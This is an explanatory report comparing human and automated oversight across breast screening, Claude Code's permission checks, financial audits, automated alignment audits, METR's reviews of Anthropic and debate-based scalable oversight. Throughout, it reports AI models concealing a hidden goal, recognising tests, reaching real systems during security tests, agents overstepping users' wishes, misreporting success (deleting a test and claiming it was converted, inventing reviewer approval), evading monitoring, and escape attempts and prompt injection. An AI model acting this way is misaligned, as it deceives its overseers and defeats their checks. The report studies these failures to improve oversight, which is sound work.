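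The interim and full results show why this is hard to judge from the trial itself. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Among the remaining 26,000, the rates work out to roughly 7 and 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got better at using the AI. A decline in their unaided reading would also have widened the gap and made the AI look better than it was. But only about 60 cancers were found without AI in the later group, so the drop from 5.1 to 4.5 could easily be chance.

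### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Manual approval was Claude Code's default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

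Anthropic makes the case for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The contrast is more informative than the approval rate alone, although people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

Many users had already stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let certain shell commands run without a permission prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode may well mean more checking than before.

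To compare human review with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being measured. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
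|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89.0%. If both had to approve every command, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding the human check would therefore have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, and people would have been asked about every command. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have blocked about 16, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

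The automated check is unlikely to owe the gap to blocking too much. A check that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate, but in Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 commands and other actions from its employees' real work.

The study also gives the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may be due to differences between people, since someone who approves everything quickly is likely to get through more prompts. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might bring testers back to 17%, but they would still let through about five in six dangerous commands.

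### How much the tester study can bear

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and had already decided to promote auto mode. The testers were working on unfamiliar code in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm. Someone protecting their own company's database would probably check more carefully and know better which commands were out of place. But the commands were plainly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made the task easier than real work.

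These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. The differences matter more when deciding whether to add a person to the automated check. If an attentive owner caught half of the 116 commands that the check missed, the joint catch rate would be 94.5%.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction in an earlier, more cautious article, calling the switch to an automated check a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified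 the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a far higher miss rate. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found that most misses on such tasks concerned limits users had never stated, and that misses fell sharply once the requests included them. Human approval may be most useful for these unstated limits, because users know what they meant even when they didn't write it down.

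The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

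These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The model that graded the sessions could also miss some of the same problems as the automated check.

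Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without any permission checks, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Willison (2026) notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode and wants more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He would also rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

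Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Auto mode also hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In the tester study, the user was by far the weaker check. But someone prompted because several actions were just blocked has more reason to look closely than someone facing the fiftieth routine request.

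### Comparing the two cases

| | Breast screening | Permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking before | Two radiologists per scan | One user per prompt |
| Human checking after | One radiologist for most scans, two for the riskiest | None for most actions |
| Catch rate before and after | 73.8% and 80.5% | 13.6% and 89.0% |
| How errors came to light | Screening, then two years of later diagnoses | Researchers planted them |
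| Who measured | University and hospital researchers with charity and public funding | The company that makes the product |

MASAI kept the radiologists, the machines and the kind of patient the same in both groups, and kept the natural mix of easy and hard cancers. The tester study was more tightly controlled in one respect, because the person and the automated check judged the same command. But its researchers chose the dangerous commands, so the 89% applies to commands like those and could be much lower for agents' actual mistakes.

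Neither comparison included a growing workload. Each group in MASAI had about the same number of women, whereas one purpose of auto mode is to let agents do more. If the tester results held in real use, dangerous commands would have to grow nearly eightfold before as many got past the automated check as used to get past users. A much smaller increase would be enough if the check misses far more on ambiguous work.

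MASAI is good evidence that a strong human check can be made lighter when software can rank the risk, a person still looks at every case, and someone counts the errors found later. The company in He and colleagues' study met few of these conditions, since many changes skipped human review and it had no comparable count of errors found later.

Anthropic's study supports replacing only a stream of small approvals that people mostly grant with little scrutiny. Its findings don't extend to reviews where people are more active, such as reading the agent's plan. Users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't show how many of those rejections are right or how many bad plans users accept.

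## What has automating audits done to their quality?

The evidence on automated audits is weaker than the evidence on breast screening, mainly because auditors rarely learn what they missed. A cancer that radiologists overlook is usually found within a few years, but a misstatement in a company's accounts may never be discovered, and a hidden flaw in an AI model may go unnoticed until it does damage. Financial auditors have used automated tools for longer than AI developers have, and a regulator inspects their work, so their record is the better place to start.

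### What the tools do in a financial audit

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain errors or fraud serious enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Large companies record millions of transactions a year, so auditors traditionally tested a sample, along with any items that were large or looked odd. Software can check every transaction. Some tools match each recorded sale to its supporting documents. Others score every journal entry (a line in the company's books) for how unusual it is, and auditors follow up on the high scores.

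Some firms have now gone further and use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and draft the documentation, according to the *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

A hypothetical example shows the case for testing every entry. Suppose a company has a million journal entries, of which 20 are fraudulent. A random sample of 100 has about a 0.2% chance of including even one. A tool that scores all million entries might flag 500, including 12 of the fraudulent ones. If auditors recognise half of those 12 as fraudulent, they find six, far more than the sample would probably catch, even though the tool missed eight and the auditors missed another six.

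But 488 of the 500 flags are false alarms. If auditors grow used to that and recognise only one in six of the 12 fraudulent entries flagged, they find two, and the firm can still truthfully say that it tested every transaction.

A tool that checks "every transaction" checks only those in the data it received, so it can't flag a debt that nobody recorded. The firms told the FRC that each audit team must check that its data are complete and accurate, but some firms' paperwork for approving tools did not state this explicitly.

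### Certified, counted and not measured

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how the six largest audit firms in Britain certify automated tools, which means checking that a tool is reliable and suitable before auditors use it, and then maintaining it. All six firms had a certification process and tested whether tools worked as intended, for example by comparing a tool's output with the output they expected.

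The certification processes had gaps. Some firms had tools that predated formal certification and had never been through it. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents, while the others said they covered these in training and guidance. Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, and mostly relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when a change required recertification. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

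None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They monitored only some of the more widely used tools, mainly to count how many audit teams used them, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets. Without a quality measure, a usage target rewards adoption whether or not the tool helps.

Certification can't fill this gap because it tests the tool, and the quality of an audit depends on how people use its output. Even a perfectly reliable tool could make audits worse if auditors stop looking at anything it doesn't flag.

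The firms supplied this evidence in 2024, so it describes an earlier generation of tools. They were already using machine learning to pick out risky transactions, but used generative AI only for things like chatbots that helped staff. They acknowledged that AI brought risks their certification might not address, and were planning changes.

### Guidance on when to review less

In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and says it was not a response to quality problems. The human auditor remains accountable whatever the tool does.

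According to the guidance, firms can reduce the risk of bad output through tool design, certification, staff training and rules, or human review, and more of one can justify less of another. If a tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be appropriate. If auditors write their own prompts, they may need to review more, because central tests then provide less evidence of how the tool will behave when they use it.

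Reviewers can't improve the results of these tests by approving carelessly, whereas the factory inspector earned a lighter schedule by missing defects. The reasons to recertify also resemble the factory rules and include the passage of time, a materially different use, and changes that materially affect a tool's performance.

The FRC also accepts that a tool with more faulty output can be the better choice if the audit as a whole is less likely to miss a serious misstatement. The million journal entries are an example. It is harder to judge how much weight to give the results, because a tool that covers every item may provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor who examines a few closely. According to the guidance, it may be impossible to compare the two quantitatively.

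Two omissions by the FRC matter for telling whether oversight has become more efficient or has eroded. The FRC found that no large firm measured how its tools affected audit quality, but it says only that monitoring this "may provide valuable information". It also sets aside the risk that people's knowledge and expertise erode over time, because it concentrates on the quality of individual audits. A firm could follow the guidance closely and still lose the people who can tell when a tool is wrong.

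The guidance does mention an arrangement that could supply the missing measurement. When firms pilot a tool with a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the alternative procedures in full, which produces two sets of findings for the same audit. By recording which errors each set contained, a firm could learn what the tool misses and what its people miss, with almost no extra work.

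### What the inspections can and can't show

The FRC is also changing how it checks audit quality. Its inspectors read individual audits and assess each firm's system of quality management, which is its arrangements for preventing, finding and correcting poor work. In the July 2026 review, the FRC says it now puts more emphasis on these systems, partly because it is growing more confident in them at the largest firms as they mature. It also says, "We are not reducing our regulatory effort".

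The number of audits inspected supports this, falling only from 120 to 116. But smaller firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers will have narrower inspections. The FRC is also trying out a rota at the four largest firms for checking that audit stays separate from the rest of the business, under which it fully reviews two firms and gets written confirmations from the other two.

Relying on a firm's own system makes sense if the firm's view of its work agrees with an outsider's, but at BDO the two differed. The results of the firm's internal inspections had recently improved, yet only 50% of the BDO audits that the FRC inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same as the year before. The FRC called the level of recurring findings "unacceptable". The two sets of inspectors may have looked at different kinds of audit, and the FRC inspected only a small number at BDO.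 Still, a regulator that had stopped reading individual audits would have seen only the improvement in the internal results.

Targeted inspection depends on choosing the targets well. At the six largest firms, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits to those it had picked for risk, market impact or sector, and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. This is reassuring about the audits it usually skips, but it also suggests that the FRC's selection doesn't pick out the badly done audits. A poor audit of a big bank is still worth finding, even if poor audits are no more common there. The FRC could make this comparison only because it inspected some audits it would not normally have selected.

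The inspection results themselves are mixed. The table gives the share of inspections with findings, among those in which inspectors looked at the area.

| Area of the audit | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment (assets worth less than the accounts state) | 47% | 49% |
| Revenue | 19% | 24% |
| Valuation of investments, property and financial assets | 33% | 29% |
| Provisions, including expected credit losses | 50% | 30% |
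| Inventory | 48% | 26% |
| Ethics and independence | 53% | 36% |

The first two rows could support the claim that automation harms audits, and the last three could support the opposite. Overall, 79% of inspected audits in each year needed no more than limited improvements, while the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three.

The rise in impairment findings is too small to show a real change. The published counts are consistent with findings in about 24 of 51 inspections in the first year and 28 of 57 in the second. With so few inspections, chance alone could move the share by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

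Even a large change would be hard to attribute to automation, because the figures compare one year's audits with another's rather than audits that used a tool with audits that didn't. The FRC inspects different companies each year and had changed how it selects some of them. Firms were also improving training, planning and supervision. And inspectors judge whether the auditors did enough work to support their opinion, which is different from finding an error in the accounts.

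Generative AI can't have had much influence on these results, because the FRC's inspectors saw limited use of it. They more often saw tools that score transactions or match evidence. Those tools have little to do with impairment, where the usual complaint is that auditors did not properly challenge the assumptions behind a valuation, such as a forecast of future sales. One argument for automation is that it frees auditors to think harder about such judgements. If so, the benefit should appear in impairment work, but it hasn't yet.

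The FRC plans a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits.

### Fewer hours, and fewer corrections

In *Audit effort and earnings management*, Caramanis and Lennox (2008) used records of hours worked on nearly 10,000 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. Where auditors worked fewer hours, unusual accounting adjustments more often raised profits, and more companies nudged their earnings up enough to avoid reporting a loss.

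This is fairly good evidence that hours matter, because auditors tend to spend more time on clients they distrust, which should have made the long audits look worse. But in the 1990s fewer hours generally meant less checking, so the evidence doesn't show that replacing an hour of work with software also lowers quality.

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering that question in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* They used more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest audit firms to estimate how much each firm had invested in AI staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in this investment was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. It was also associated with 0.9% lower fees, and with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

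Restatements are auditing's closest equivalent to interval cancers, so this is the best sign so far that automation reduced human effort without letting more errors through. The evidence is much weaker than the Swedish trial's because firms weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those that hire AI specialists may be improving in other ways. Companies can also correct only the errors that someone discovers, and that is often the auditor, so an audit firm that became worse at finding mistakes could see fewer restatements for a while. The data are also too old to cover generative AI.

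### How an automated audit of an AI model works

AI developers audit their models before release to find out how they behave, including whether they deceive users, help with crimes or resist correction. People used to do most of this by talking to the model and reading its answers. Much of it now runs automatically, in roughly this order:

1. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide its own mistake from a client".
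2. A second AI model, the auditor, turns this into a scenario. It plays the user, invents files and the results of commands, and keeps changing its approach to draw the behaviour out.
3. A third model, the grader, reads the transcript and scores it for a list of bad behaviours.
4. People read a selection of transcripts, usually those with the worst scores, and decide what they mean.

Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates audits, in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Researchers can use it to test an idea in minutes instead of spending days building a scenario, which makes audits faster and broader.

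A flaw can be missed at each of the last three steps. Suppose the auditor brings out a certain flaw 70% of the time, the grader flags it in 90% of those cases, and people read half of the flagged transcripts. People will then see the flaw about 32% of the time. Running more conversations makes the auditor more likely to bring out the flaw, but it also gives people more to read, which tends to lower the share of flagged transcripts they read.

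### How much automated auditors find

The most direct comparison between automated and human audits uses a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to have a hidden goal. The model sought high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even when this served users badly, and concealed that it was doing so. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

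Later that year, Bricken and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single run found the hidden goal about 13% of the time, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised this to 42%. The agent appears to have been far cheaper than the human teams but less successful, though four teams are too few to give a precise human success rate.

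Bricken and colleagues also built an agent that probes a model broadly, much as in the steps above. It found seven of the ten behaviours that the researchers had planted. With only ten tested, its true detection rate for behaviours of this kind could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An audit could find all ten and still miss a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

The grading step seems to work better than the probing. When Anthropic released Bloom, another automated testing tool, in December 2025, its researchers compared AI graders' scores with people's on 40 transcripts. The best grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is close agreement, but it doesn't measure what share of bad transcripts the grader catches. A grader could overlook the worst transcript, rank the other 39 well, and still get a high correlation.

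These tests at least measure quality, which the audit firms had not done. They date from 2025 and come from a developer testing its own methods. The auditing models have become much more capable since then, so the success rates have probably risen, unless the models under audit have become harder to read at the same pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a worrying limitation: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An automated audit can produce thousands of clean transcripts from a model that behaves well because it has noticed the audit.

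### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

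OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests with a fixed set of questions, because a computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight and spreading them over six months would add nothing. The reply is less convincing for abilities that testers discover by taking time to get to know a model and try something odd. The tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that such slow discovery used to matter.

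OpenAI's reply was about speed, but a faster test is fully efficient only if it finds as much as the slower one. To show that quality had survived, OpenAI could have tested the same model with both the old and new processes and compared how many dangerous abilities each found.

### Who reads 481 million transcripts?

Companies also use automated audits after testing, to search the records of what their models have done. The limits of these searches became clear in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

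Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. In the first, Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

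The problem resembles unrecorded debt in a financial audit. Even a very good tool won't find an incident in a file that nobody gave it. Preparing for an outside audit can also expose such gaps, which is how Anthropic's staff found this one.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

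Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the search can find other kinds of incidents.

Both figures count what software read. At one minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts alone would keep one person busy for about 77 working years, so people can have read only a small fraction of them. That isn't necessarily a weakness, but an outsider could better judge the search by knowing how many of the transcripts Claude had cleared were also read by people, and how many problems those people found. A company that publishes only the size of its scan has the same problem as the audit firms that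 counted users.

Outsiders use the same methods. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which is a reason not to treat an agent's report of its own checks as proof that they happened.

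These figures would probably not exist without automation, because reading 8,600 sessions at ten minutes each would take over 1,400 hours. But rates this low are sensitive to grading mistakes, since false alarms in 1% of sessions would account for half of a 2% rate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside auditors can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it ran through all of the model's behaviour. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the alignment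 assessment.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

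Oversight here may be both efficient and eroded, since the results are good mainly because the models can't yet do much harm. This is less reassuring with each new model, unless monitoring improves faster than the models do.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

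METR had much better access for a second set of reviews, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

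The auditor gained better access to evidence, but readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Commercial secrecy justifies some of these redactions. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where they would most like to check it.

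Nobody has measured how often METR catches flaws, either, but some indirect evidence suggests that its reviewers do more than approve reports. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. An auditor who regularly disagrees, and whose objections lead to changes, is probably reading closely. Giving METR a report with a known flaw and checking whether it noticed would provide stronger evidence.

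### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

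OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the measures the company had put in place after a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI paused its most advanced training. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

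The 35 seconds measures speed, which matters because a slow stop might come too late, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to give the order when they should. OpenAI's practice of having its strongest models continually try to find ways out of their containment comes nearer to measuring quality. Each attempt is a test with a known right answer, so the share that succeed and the share that monitoring detects would give something like a catch rate. That rate would apply only to the kinds of escape those models try, and a model that wanted to keep a weakness for later might not try its best.

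The release reviews are harder to assess. A review at every stage gives someone a chance to object, but its value depends on how often reviewers delay or change a release, and on whether problems turn up later that they should have seen. A safety case may make a weak review harder to spot, because a long, orderly argument looks thorough even if nobody has tried to find flaws in it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The outside assessors get a secure place to work on site, and protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This access should let them see more than a reviewer who gets only a finished report.

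## Can AI help people check work they cannot judge alone?

Better access doesn't help an assessor who can't judge what they find. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. They use AI to turn one hard judgement into a few easier ones. If they work, people could spend less time on each item and still find as many errors.

### Critique, debate and decomposition

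In critique, a model looks for flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether each flaw is real. Suppose an AI has written 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A critic model objects to 9 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones. The person then has 59 specific objections to check instead of 1,000 answers.

Critique fails when the critic misses a flaw, because the person then has no reason to look there, or when the person can't tell the 9 real flaws from the 50 false alarms. To find out how good a critic is, researchers need work in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such work in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

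In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. Debaters can also narrow a dispute. If they disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation, the honest one can point to the half that contains the first error, then to the quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

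Theorists have proved that some forms of debate need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in those proofs an algorithm does the verifying and only occasionally consults a person. In practice the person often does all the verifying, and may make mistakes. Debate can also fail because both debaters are wrong, or because the dishonest one builds an argument too complicated for anyone to refute.

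Decomposition splits a large question into parts that people can check separately. To decide whether a software update is safe, for example, reviewers might ask whether it changes who can read customer data and whether anyone can undo it, then combine the answers. If the conclusion depends on every part, one mistake can make it wrong. A reviewer who judges each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time gets all 20 right only 36% of the time.

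Some parts of a divided question may also be nearly as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from safety research: deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Dividing a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

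*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines decomposition with something like debate. The models work together to reduce their disagreement to a small question, and the judge checks only that question. The results favour this method over debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models. The method can't expose an error that the models share, because they don't disagree about it.

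### People who checked an AI's answers did no better than the AI

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways to help people check an AI's answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, people questioned the AI in a chat. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. In the second, people read the AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

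| | Chat study | Research study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| AI alone | 75% correct | 75% correct |
| People checking the AI, no extra help | 69% | 74% |
| People checking the AI, with extra help | 73% | 73% |

Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%. Participants in the research study must therefore have introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, despite hours of work. The extra help did not significantly change overall accuracy in either study.

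Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and confirming them may have made the conclusion seem more credible without supporting the faulty step.

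Some of the chat study's results were more encouraging. People moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Those who had read arguments for both sides were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Many participants who overcame a wrong answer did so by getting the AI to contradict itself. That tactic will work less well on models that are wrong without contradicting themselves.

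Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult a model did better than either people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions in that data and found that participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. People may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy makes sense for scoring well, but it offers no protection when the model knows more than the person about everything.

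These results cover only simple forms of help, two-choice questions, non-experts and models from 2023. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI-written research questions were likely to lead people in a useful direction, so better guidance might have helped. Recchia and colleagues say their findings reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

### Debate works when the judge checks the objection

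*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found better results for people. It covers five experiments with 507 participants. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single model argued for the statement researchers had assigned it, and accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

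The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started ten points below the other group, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores were nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgements and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. A team could perhaps accept verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident after a debate and send the rest to experts, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

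After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results for debate on coding tasks and logic puzzles. They let the models choose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were wrong. Debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions than letting models defend their answers without a debate, equally well in four and better in one. In one coding condition, when both debaters were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% without one. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Showing the judge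 only the answers usually worked at least as well as debate.

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported conditions under which debate does help. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The gains in the table are in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column covers only cases where the judge reached the right verdict after a debate.

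| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over one-sided argument | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

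Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge tested the critic's objections. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds in the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe two cases that show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a counterexample in which the program accepted a total of 3 for three points,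 which need at least 5. The judge could easily check this and changed its verdict.

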